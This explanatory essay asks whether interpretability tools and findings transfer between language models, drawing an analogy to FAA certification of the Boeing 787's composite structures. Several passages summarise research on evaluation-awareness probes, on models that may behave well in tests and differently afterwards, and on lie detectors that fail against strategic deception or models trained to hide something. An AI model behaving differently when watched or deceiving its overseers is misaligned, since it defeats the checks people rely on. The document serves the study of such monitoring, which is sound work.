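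Aluminum conducts heat well, so fuel behind the skin carries heat away and prevents hot spots. This helps the wing keep its strength, usually for longer than passengers need to evacuate. The heat also evaporates fuel quickly, until the mixture in the tank contains too much vapor to ignite easily. Tests and accident records supported these conclusions for aluminum, but not for composites. The FAA had already approved composite fuel tanks in the horizontal tails of some airplanes, but still considered the 787's wing tanks a new kind of construction.

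Boeing had to show that the wings and tanks could withstand a fuel fire for at least five minutes, with small and large amounts of fuel and any other critical amount. The FAA saw little benefit in a longer requirement, because by then the fire would have affected the rest of the airplane. Unlike an aluminum wing, the composite wing did not inherently meet the FAA's separate standard for limiting flammable vapor in the tanks, because it conducts heat less well. Boeing proposed a system that fills the space above the fuel with nitrogen-enriched air.

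For fires inside the airplane, the FAA had standards for insulation and some other materials in hidden areas but none for the fuselage structure, as it explained in a separate notice in the Federal Register (2007). The agency required Boeing to show that the composite fuselage would resist the spread of flames and that any gases it gave off would not be hazardous. No suitable laboratory test was ready, so engineers had to develop one as well as obtain the result. In slides from June 2007, also titled *Special Conditions*, FAA fire researchers still listed the test's heat, duration and pass mark as open questions.

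Boeing later reported that the composite structure posed no greater toxic hazard in fire tests than an aluminum fuselage and took significantly longer to burn through. Boeing has an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible that the new material performed better in a fire. The FAA, which had not claimed that composites were more dangerous, had asked for evidence because experience with aluminum could not show whether they were more or less safe.

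The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) on tire debris addressed a less obvious assumption, that wing skin was strong enough to go untested. An earlier rule required the access panels under a wing's fuel tanks to resist fragments of a burst tire, but not the skin around them, since experience had shown that thick aluminum skin could withstand the fragments. Applied to the 787, the rule would have left most of the composite surface untested, so the FAA extended the requirement to the surrounding wing. It also told Boeing to consider pressure waves in the fuel, because in the Concorde accident of 2000, debris had ruptured a tank without first penetrating it.

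GAO concluded that the FAA had followed its own process in setting these conditions and monitoring Boeing's compliance, but it did not make its own engineering assessment of the airplane. Experts still saw limited information about how composite structures behave as a concern for maintenance and repair, although none of those GAO interviewed thought the risks extraordinary. In 2007 the FAA had described the special conditions as first steps toward general standards for composite airplanes, but it was still issuing them for individual models in 2014, when the Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2014) covered the composite fuel tanks of the Airbus A350-900.

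## What exactly is carried from one model to another

Engineers who switched from metal to composites could keep some of their procedures but needed new data. Interpretability researchers also need to separate what they can reuse from what they must redo, because "this probe works" can refer to four different things. A method is a procedure that researchers can run on many models, such as training a probe. A fitted tool is a particular probe or sparse autoencoder, whose parameters were learned from one model. A finding is a claim about how a particular model works. A validation result is evidence that a tool's readings are accurate, from testing it on cases where researchers already know the right answer.

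### Following one probe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They built a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well in safety tests and differently afterwards.

Nguyen and colleagues built their probe from pairs of texts. In one pair, a user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and the answer is "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. At each of the model's 80 layers, they averaged the activations at the answers that indicated a test and subtracted the average at the answers that did not. They used the resulting direction as the probe's weights. To score a new prompt, they averaged the probe's output over all the prompt's tokens.

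The fitted tool was the direction at layer 23. Nguyen and colleagues validated it on prompts already labeled as tests or ordinary use by measuring the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probe reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. They picked the best layer on the same prompts, so 0.816 is probably slightly too high. They found that Llama distinguishes internally between tests and ordinary use, most clearly around layers 23 and 24.

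| | In this example | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subtracting one average activation from another | Access to its activations |
| Fitted tool | The direction at layer 23 | Fitting a new direction |
| Finding | Llama-3.3-70B distinguishes tests from ordinary use | A new investigation |
| Validation result | AUROC of 0.816 on labeled prompts | New cases with known answers |

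Reusing the method takes little compute. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, using about 30 hours on a graphics processor. The fitted tool is harder to reuse. It has one weight for each number in the activation, so it does not even fit a model with longer or shorter activations unless someone first converts it, for example with a linear map.

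A fitted tool may still carry over between closely related models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, fitted similar probes to successive training stages of two Olmo models. They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was at least 0.998 among the three later stages, but between those stages and the base model it was 0.72 for the smaller Olmo and 0.83 for the larger.

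Refitting always produces a direction, whether or not that direction detects anything. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the procedure on 11 models. The best AUROC ranged from 0.873 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.586, not much better than guessing, in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The best layer was near the start of some models and near the end of others. Manek also warns that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt looks more like a test, because the procedure fits the direction on answers but averages the score over whole prompts. Without labeled prompts, someone who refitted the probe might not know whether higher or lower scores indicate a test, or how far to trust them.

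Researchers know which prompts came from a benchmark, so labels are easy to obtain here. But the labels describe the prompt, not whether the model represents it as a test. Heidari and colleagues compared their probes' outputs with what six models wrote about being tested, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19. The models rarely mentioned a test, so their statements can't replace labeled cases.

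A lie detector that works on one kind of lie may not work on others, even within the same model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With activations from one layer, 100 labeled conversations were enough for an average AUROC of 0.92. With more layers and 3,000 conversations, the average reached 0.99 in validation on the kind of lie used in training, where the instructions told the model to deceive. On other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a harmful question, the average was 0.67.

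Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions, and a misleading prompt may change what a model believes instead of making it lie. A detector trained on simple lies might also recognize strategic ones, but nobody can check this without labeled examples of strategic deception. Finding cases with known answers can be an unsolved research problem, even if retraining a probe takes only a few hours.

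### When two models have the same mechanism

It is also not obvious what it would mean for a finding about one model to be true of another. Suppose head 1 in layer 3 of one model copies names. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 in layer 3 of another model to do the same, even if that model has the same mechanism elsewhere.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways mechanisms in two models might correspond. Trott takes inspiration from neurophysiologists, who compare cells across brains by properties such as function, connections and timing.

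| Axis | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The point in training when those components appear |
| Positional | Their location, either the same layer or the same relative depth |
| Relational | How they interact with other components |
| Configurational | The region or shape they occupy in the space of the model's weights or activations |

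Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. Agreement on the other axes makes it more plausible that two models work the same way, and disagreement shows which part of a finding did not carry over.

His main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B C and later A B, an induction head helps the model predict C. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains how it relies on a second head in an earlier layer, which records at each position what the previous token was. The record at C's position is therefore B. When B appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies the token there, which is C.

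Researchers can look for such heads in any model whose attention they can measure. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a standard test in which the model reads a random sequence of n tokens twice. Each head's score is

score = (1/n) × Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over positions i = n + 1 to 2n

where α(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from position i to position j. A head scores close to 1 if, throughout the second copy, it attends to the token that came next in the first copy.

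Induction heads appear in models of many sizes by this functional test, but the test does not measure the full mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined the heads by their copying behavior because the weights of large models were much harder to analyze than those of small ones. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that attention does not fully capture whether a head copies the token. Models can also depend on these heads to different degrees. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from models and tested their predictions on an artificial sequence task. Predictions fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They got much worse in a model with 3 billion parameters but stayed above chance, so something else in that model was contributing to its predictions.

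Induction heads seem to form at a similar point in training across models, but this may be because developers chose similar training settings, which makes the shared timing weaker evidence of any deeper similarity. Barez and colleagues report that the heads studied in 2022 formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Aoyama and colleagues found that in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the timing depended on the training settings and not detectably on model size. The number of tokens was proportional to B^0.63 × C^0.38, where B is the number of text sequences in each training step and C is the length of each sequence. Doubling B would delay the heads by about 55%, measured in tokens.

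Position varies more between models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found high induction scores scattered across the layers of Pythia models but concentrated in certain middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5 models. On the relational axis, the mechanism that researchers worked out in small models includes a partnership with an earlier head. If they have measured only copying in a large model, they would still have to check for that partnership. Trott cites evidence of correspondence on four axes and makes no claim about the configurational one.

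### Thirty-six small models

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on a simpler component, heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained nine times from different random starting points (seeds). At 16 stages of training, he gave all 36 models sentences from ten English stories and calculated the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

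In nearly all the models, strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Trott tracked the strongest previous-token head in each model over time and correlated the curves. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they look. In larger models, the heads consistently appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak.

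A researcher who had found the head in one model could predict when it would appear in another far more accurately than where it would appear. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their locations varied even more across models of different sizes.

This evidence comes from an easy case, because the Pythia models differ in little except size and random seed. They share the training settings that Aoyama and colleagues found to control when induction heads form. Trott also measured only attention patterns and did not remove the heads to see whether the models' predictions depended on them, so the experiment does not show whether the heads do the same job in every model.

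Trott chose a simple component and a narrow group of models. He answers the objection to this choice by calling it a lower bound, since if findings can carry over at all, they should do so here. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment, but success in the easiest case gives little reason to expect findings to carry over from GPT-2 small to a frontier model.

Another objection is that interpretability researchers may only want to describe individual models. Trott answers that many of them are looking for general mechanisms, and that without any, the field would be far less manageable, because researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those models stopped changing. Others might say that two components match as long as they do the same job. Trott agrees that a match requires at least this, but argues that the other axes can increase confidence in the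 match and reveal differences worth explaining.

Automation poses a more serious challenge, because if software could quickly find the circuits in every new model, nobody would need to infer them from an older one. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble each other. For a safety decision, though, the objection is strong, since analyzing the target directly is better than guessing from the source. Someone would still have to show that the software's results were correct on the new model.

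Most developers do not release multiple seeds or intermediate training checkpoints. Trott accepts that this makes the question hard to study, but he considers it no less important and notes that Pythia and OLMo 2 already allow some of this work. For closed frontier models, only the developer could test the developmental axis.

### Repeating the analysis on the same model

Before testing whether a result carries over to another model, researchers can check whether they can reproduce it on the same model. Some circuits fail a version of this check. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, including the one about Mary and John. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuit found on one variant explained the model's behavior on the other, but the second variant's circuit did not explain the model's behavior on the first.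 A finding may therefore depend on how the researcher phrased the task.

Probes can be fairly repeatable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained several probe designs with 100 seeds each on a 9-billion-parameter model, and the best seed beat the median by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues' method uses no random starting values, so the same pairs of texts always give the same direction. Different texts can still give a better or worse probe, and the six training sets in their study produced AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829.

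Sparse autoencoders are much less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them on the same model and data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the direction that represents it. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In smaller dictionaries for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, 42% were. When they compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

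Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while its closest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to punctuation. A researcher who finds no feature related to deception in one dictionary might have found one in a dictionary trained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

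*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which features to trust. The team trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Their matching rule was looser than that of Paulo and Belrose, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capitals or punctuation.

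Unstable features as a group covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. However, each run divided that region into features differently. More training made features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Good reconstruction and a convincing explanation don't guarantee that a feature will reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a version trained on 500 million tokens. For one autoencoder design on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, training on 5 million tokens gave almost as good a reconstruction as the full version, but only 2% of the features matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders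 on a GPT-2 whose parameters were still random. Automated explanations of the features could still score well, although the model had learned nothing. The repeatability test revealed the problem, since few of the features reappeared with a new seed.

Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run. Their classifier used six statistics about each feature in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869. The most useful statistic was how closely other features in the dictionary surrounded the feature. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

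The classifier is also a fitted tool, and Lim and colleagues tested it on other models. On Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it worked almost as well as classifiers trained on those models. On GPT-2 small, its AUROC was 0.414, worse than guessing, because one of the six statistics varied 142 times as much there as in the original model and dominated the score. Rescaling the statistics for GPT-2, which required no labels, raised the AUROC to 0.772. But Lim and colleagues could detect both the failure and the improvement only because they had trained several autoencoders on GPT-2 and already knew which features were stable.

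## What changes when the same kind of model gets larger

Lim and colleagues' classifier worked on Pythia models up to six times larger than its source model but failed on GPT-2 small, which is closer in size to the source model. A difference in size can therefore matter less than a difference in architecture or training. To measure the effect of size alone, researchers need models that share a design and training data, and the Pythia suite comes closest to this. A heavier version of an existing airplane is the nearest equivalent in aviation, and the original tests may be enough for it.

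### Circuits in the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They tested the behavior of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. Their four tasks included the one about Mary and John. In the other three, the model had to choose a pronoun that fits a name, a verb that agrees with its subject, or a war's end year that is later than its start year. For each model and task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance.

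Tigges and colleagues examined the Mary and John circuit most closely, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The main steps, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one, were the same at every size. To check this, they measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. The circuits differed in small ways. For instance, the one in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads and relied on induction heads to detect the repetition.

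The heads also appeared at similar times. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. Larger models did not always learn faster. On the Mary and John task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. As in Trott's experiment, the shared training settings may explain much of the similarity in timing.

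The particular heads changed, even within one model. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept giving the right answers. A description of the circuit that recorded only the head's position would have been wrong later in training, even though the circuit's steps stayed the same.

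Circuits also contained more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and the number of components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had more heads doing the same job, not necessarily more specialized heads. This makes ablation harder to interpret, because switching off one of ten similar heads may have little effect.

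These results come from simple tasks that nearly all the models could do equally well. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, and that the similarities might not hold outside the Pythia suite. Their 80% threshold also allows for differences, since a larger model could have another mechanism that accounts for the rest of its performance.

Later work supports the finding that circuits spread out as models grow. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared 75 circuits in five Pythia models. The circuits contained about 30% of all connections in the 70-million-parameter model and about 3% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. This is consistent with Tigges and colleagues, because larger models have far more connections in total, so a small share can still be a large number. The smallest model was also less accurate, scoring between 30% and 67% depending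 on how common the tokens were, while every larger model scored at least 92.9%.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. The circuits for writing information to memory and reading it back had no detectable effect at 0.6 billion parameters, although the model could answer some of the questions. They appeared at 4 billion. At that size, ablating the 20 most important features had nearly the full effect, but at 8 and 14 billion, ablating more features kept increasing the effect. Ablating only 20 in the larger models would therefore have missed part of the circuit.

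Size may not be the only cause of such differences, and *Architecture, Not Scale* argues that the design of a model's attention matters more. Many comparisons also include only models of modest size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five models with at most 4 billion parameters and found a trade-off between how consistent circuits are across examples of a task and how specific they are to that task. It left open whether larger models would show the same trade-off.

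### A task that only the largest model could do

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, but some abilities appear only in larger models, so there is no small-model circuit to compare against. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied one such ability in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), using Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. At the time, most known circuits came from models hundreds of times smaller.

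Chinchilla answered 68% of multiple-choice questions with the correct letter, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. These smaller versions also failed an artificial test that only required matching a given word to one of four options, so the problem was not just a lack of knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues therefore studied how Chinchilla finds the letter once it has identified the correct answer.

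They used three existing methods. Logit attribution estimates how much each component directly contributes to the model's score for a possible next token. It relies on the running total described earlier. The contribution of a component with output f is

contribution = (1/r) × W f

where W converts an activation into a score for each token and r is a scaling factor from the model's final step. Lieberum and colleagues then subtracted the average contribution to the four letters. If a head added 3 to the score for A and 1 to each of the others, its average would be 1.5, and its net contribution to A would also be 1.5.

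Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 multilayer perceptrons. Of these, 32 heads and 13 perceptrons accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. To test whether these 45 components caused the answer, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from a different input. They ran the model on one question and inserted the 45 components' activations from another question with a different correct letter. The model mostly switched to the second question's letter.

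Attention visualization showed which parts of the text each head attended to. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attended from the end of the question to the letter of the right option and raised that letter's score. Earlier heads carried information from the text of the right answer to the end of the question, which helped the correct letter heads attend to the right letter. One of these earlier heads had a small direct contribution but a large effect under patching, so logit attribution alone would have understated its importance.

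All three methods worked at this size, but the two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when Lieberum and colleagues patched them one at a time. The researchers suspected that later components were compensating, as Wang and colleagues had seen in GPT-2 small, but had no satisfying explanation.

They then investigated what information the correct letter heads use. They compressed the part of each head that determines where it attends to three dimensions, without reducing performance on ordinary questions. This suggested a simple rule, that the head selects a label by its position in the list. If the third answer is correct, the head attends to the third label, whatever that label is.

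To test the rule, Lieberum and colleagues changed the format of the questions. Changing the punctuation between options made little difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by prediction loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads didn't seem to contribute. The heads therefore used both a general representation of position in a list and something specific to the usual letters. The rule would be a poor guide to how they would handle unusual labels, such as 1, 2, C and D.

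Lieberum and colleagues' study of Chinchilla is the clearest case of a method that carries over to a much larger model but gives an incomplete finding. It does not show that the model's size made the finding incomplete. The circuit found in GPT-2 small is also incomplete, and the researchers could not compare Chinchilla with its smaller versions, which lack the ability being studied. They also did most of the analysis by hand and traced only the last part of the circuit in detail.

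Other researchers have since studied how models match letters to answers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) extended the analysis to different answer symbols and to models at different stages of training, and proposed a hypothesis for how models adapt to unfamiliar symbols. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), researchers argued in 2025 that models may first identify the position of the correct answer and then look up its symbol, much as Lieberum and colleagues had suggested. Researchers can also now run core interpretability techniques on models much larger than Chinchilla, as Goodfire did with Kimi K2 Thinking.

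### Whether larger models are easier for people to understand

One reason to expect larger models to be more interpretable is that they have room to keep unrelated things in separate components, while a small model may have to use one component for several. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine image-recognition models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, some trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million.

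In one study, people saw images that strongly or weakly activated a single unit, a small component of the model, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. With real images as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the smallest, which was almost ten years old, and some appeared slightly harder.

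Even the 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. In tests of two of the models with slightly less extreme images, scores fell sharply. The study also covered only single units. If a model represents a feature as a combination of many units, as sparse autoencoders assume, features could become clearer with size even if individual units do not.

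More recent evidence also suggests that better models aren't automatically easier to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and Goetschalckx (2026) analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people about features in six newer vision models. They asked people to predict where in an image a feature would respond and to describe what it represents. Four general-purpose models had lower interpretability scores than models of the same size that had learned from labeled images. These scores did not correlate with the models' performance on any of the tasks considered. Because the models compared were the same size, the difference points to training as a cause.

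### Probes on larger models

Probes give more encouraging results. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their six tasks included recognizing false statements, harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They built the examples in pairs that differed only in the part that determined the label, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the topic.

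They measured error as 1 minus the AUROC, so a perfect probe scores 0. For false statements, with a million labeled examples, the error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The results fit

E = 0.15 × N^−0.22

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size lowered the error by about 14%. The rate differed between families, from 7% per doubling for Ministral-3 to 24% for Qwen3.5. Making a model four times larger would therefore cut the error by about 14% in the first family and 42% in the second.

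Probes on larger models also needed fewer labeled examples. A probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 examples to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while one on the largest needed about 240. With only 500 examples, the same procedure could look nearly useless on the smallest model and work well on the largest.

Results from a small model can underestimate how well a method works on larger ones, as well as overestimate it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on nine models and found that they scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. Probe accuracy can also rise abruptly with model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained probes to read an association set up earlier in the text. They did little better than guessing on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters,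 but reached similar accuracies of 0.65 to 0.71 on models with at least 1 billion.

Probes for evaluation awareness do not always improve as models get larger. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported that they improved steadily with size across four families. Manek points out that this study usually had only one or two sizes per family, so it could have missed irregular changes within them. In his tests, the probes' AUROC on Qwen2.5 models rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at 14 billion. On Gemma 2 models, it fell with each increase in size, from 0.756 to 0.586.

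The best layer also changed with model size. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, it was near the end, but in those with 14 and 32 billion it was among the first few layers. A researcher who used the same relative depth from the smaller models would have looked at the wrong end of the larger ones.

Wu and Wei found steady improvement in the same Qwen2.5 family, so the family alone can't explain Manek's result. The training data may partly explain why the results differ. Wu and Wei trained on up to a million examples and tested on new examples of the same kind. Manek calculated each direction from 203 pairs of prompts and tested it on a different dataset. A trend that is smooth with plentiful, closely matched data may not appear when a probe has to generalize from a small set.

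*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four did better on more capable models, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a general capability score. Because the comparison used capability rather than size, and the models also differed in architecture and training, the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. It also applies only to lies that a prompt led the models to tell. Both probes did much worse on 27-billion-parameter models trained to hide something.

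### Steering larger models

Studies disagree on whether larger models are harder to steer. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, made steering vectors for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that they became less effective as the models grew. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that, at the best strength for each model, steering could work as well in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as in one with 8 billion. The larger model needed stronger steering to reach its peak, but its text also deteriorated less at high strengths. Comparing models at one fixed strength could therefore make a larger model look harder to steer than it is. This may not fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies also used different generations of Llama and different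 sets of behaviors.

### The sizes tested so far

| What researchers measured | Parameters | Change with size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John circuit | 160 million to 2.8 billion | Same main steps, more components | Tigges and colleagues |
| Memory circuits | 0.6 to 14 billion | Undetectable at first, then spread over more features | *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* |
| People's understanding of single vision units | 6.8 to 89 million | No improvement | Zimmermann and colleagues |
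| Safety probes | 0.5 to 72 billion | Lower error, at a rate that depends on the family | Wu and Wei |
| Evaluation-awareness probes | 0.5 to 32 billion | No consistent trend | Manek |
| Detection of prompted lies | 2 billion to 1 trillion | Better on more capable models | Cooney and colleagues |
| Steering refusal | 7 to 70 billion | Less effective | Ali and colleagues |

Circuits have been studied across a much narrower range of model sizes than probes. The largest model in which Tigges and colleagues traced the Mary and John circuit has a thousandth of Kimi K3's total parameters. Wu and Wei's largest model has about a fortieth of that total, but more than two-thirds as many parameters as Kimi K3 uses for each token.

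## What changes with a new architecture or a new kind of training

Frontier models differ from the Pythia models in size, but also in how attention works, how the model divides up its parameters, and what developers do after pretraining. A researcher can usually run the same method on a new design, but the result may not mean the same thing.

### Attention heads that share keys and values

At each position in a text, an attention head uses three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and the ones before it, which sets how much attention each position gets. It then adds up the values at those positions in the same proportions. In multi-head attention, the design used in GPT-2 small and Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. The output of head i is

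head_i = softmax(Q_i K_iᵀ / √d) V_i

where Q_i, K_i and V_i hold the head's queries, keys and values, d is the length of each query, and softmax turns the comparison scores into shares that add up to 1.

While a model generates text, it has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this burden by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. If a layer has h query heads and k key-value heads, each group contains r = h/k query heads, and the formula becomes

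head_i = softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g is i/r rounded down

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads in each layer, so seven query heads share each key-value head (r = 7). Query heads 0 to 6 share the first key-value head, heads 7 to 13 share the second, and so on. The model stores a seventh as many keys and values as it would if every query head had its own.

As a result, "one ablation" can mean two different things. Zeroing the values of one key-value head removes the output of seven query heads. Zeroing the output of a single query head after it has combined the values, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes, leaves the other six alone. The two procedures have the same effect in multi-head attention, so a researcher who has worked only with GPT-2 small or Pythia would have had no reason to distinguish them.

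### Pythia and Qwen2.5 on three tasks

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The first task used the sentences about Mary and John, the second tested induction on random sequences in which a pair of tokens appears twice, and the third asked for facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. For each model and task, Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted the removals needed to cause 80% of the possible damage.

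| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Induction | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Facts that all three models in the family know | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |
| All the facts that the model itself knows | 36 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than parameter count. Qwen2.5-7B needed far fewer ablations on the induction task than Pythia-1.4B, although it is about five times larger. Since many deployed models use grouped-query attention or something similar, Venkatesh argues that they may be easier to analyze than researchers assume.

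However, an ablation in Qwen2.5 seems to have removed more than an ablation in Pythia. Venkatesh writes that ablating a key-value head disables all the query heads that share it. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five heads with the highest scores on the Mary and John task share one key-value head, as one would expect if ablating any of them disabled the whole group. A group in Qwen2.5-1.5B contains six query heads, half of those in the layer, while one ablation in Pythia-1.4B removes only one of the layer's 16 heads.

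Counting query heads instead changes the comparison. At about 1.5 billion parameters, the 6 ablations for induction could have removed as many as 36 query heads in Qwen2.5, compared with 22 in Pythia. On the Mary and John task, the count would be 6 in Qwen2.5 and 2 in Pythia. For the shared facts, the Qwen2.5 circuit would still look more concentrated, with 6 heads compared with 50 in Pythia. Both ways of counting are defensible, but a researcher comparing the two designs has to use the same one for both.

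The results for facts also depend heavily on which facts the test includes. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only 4 on all 357 facts that it knew. The Qwen2.5 models had a different shared set of 230 facts, and their prompts were questions and answers instead of sentences to complete. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper reports eight ablations in its text but one in its table.

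Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, training procedure and tokenizer, any of which could affect how a model arranges its circuits. To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, someone would have to train matched models with and without shared keys and values. The comparison shows that results from Pythia can be a poor guide to Qwen2.5, but it doesn't show that grouped-query attention is the reason.

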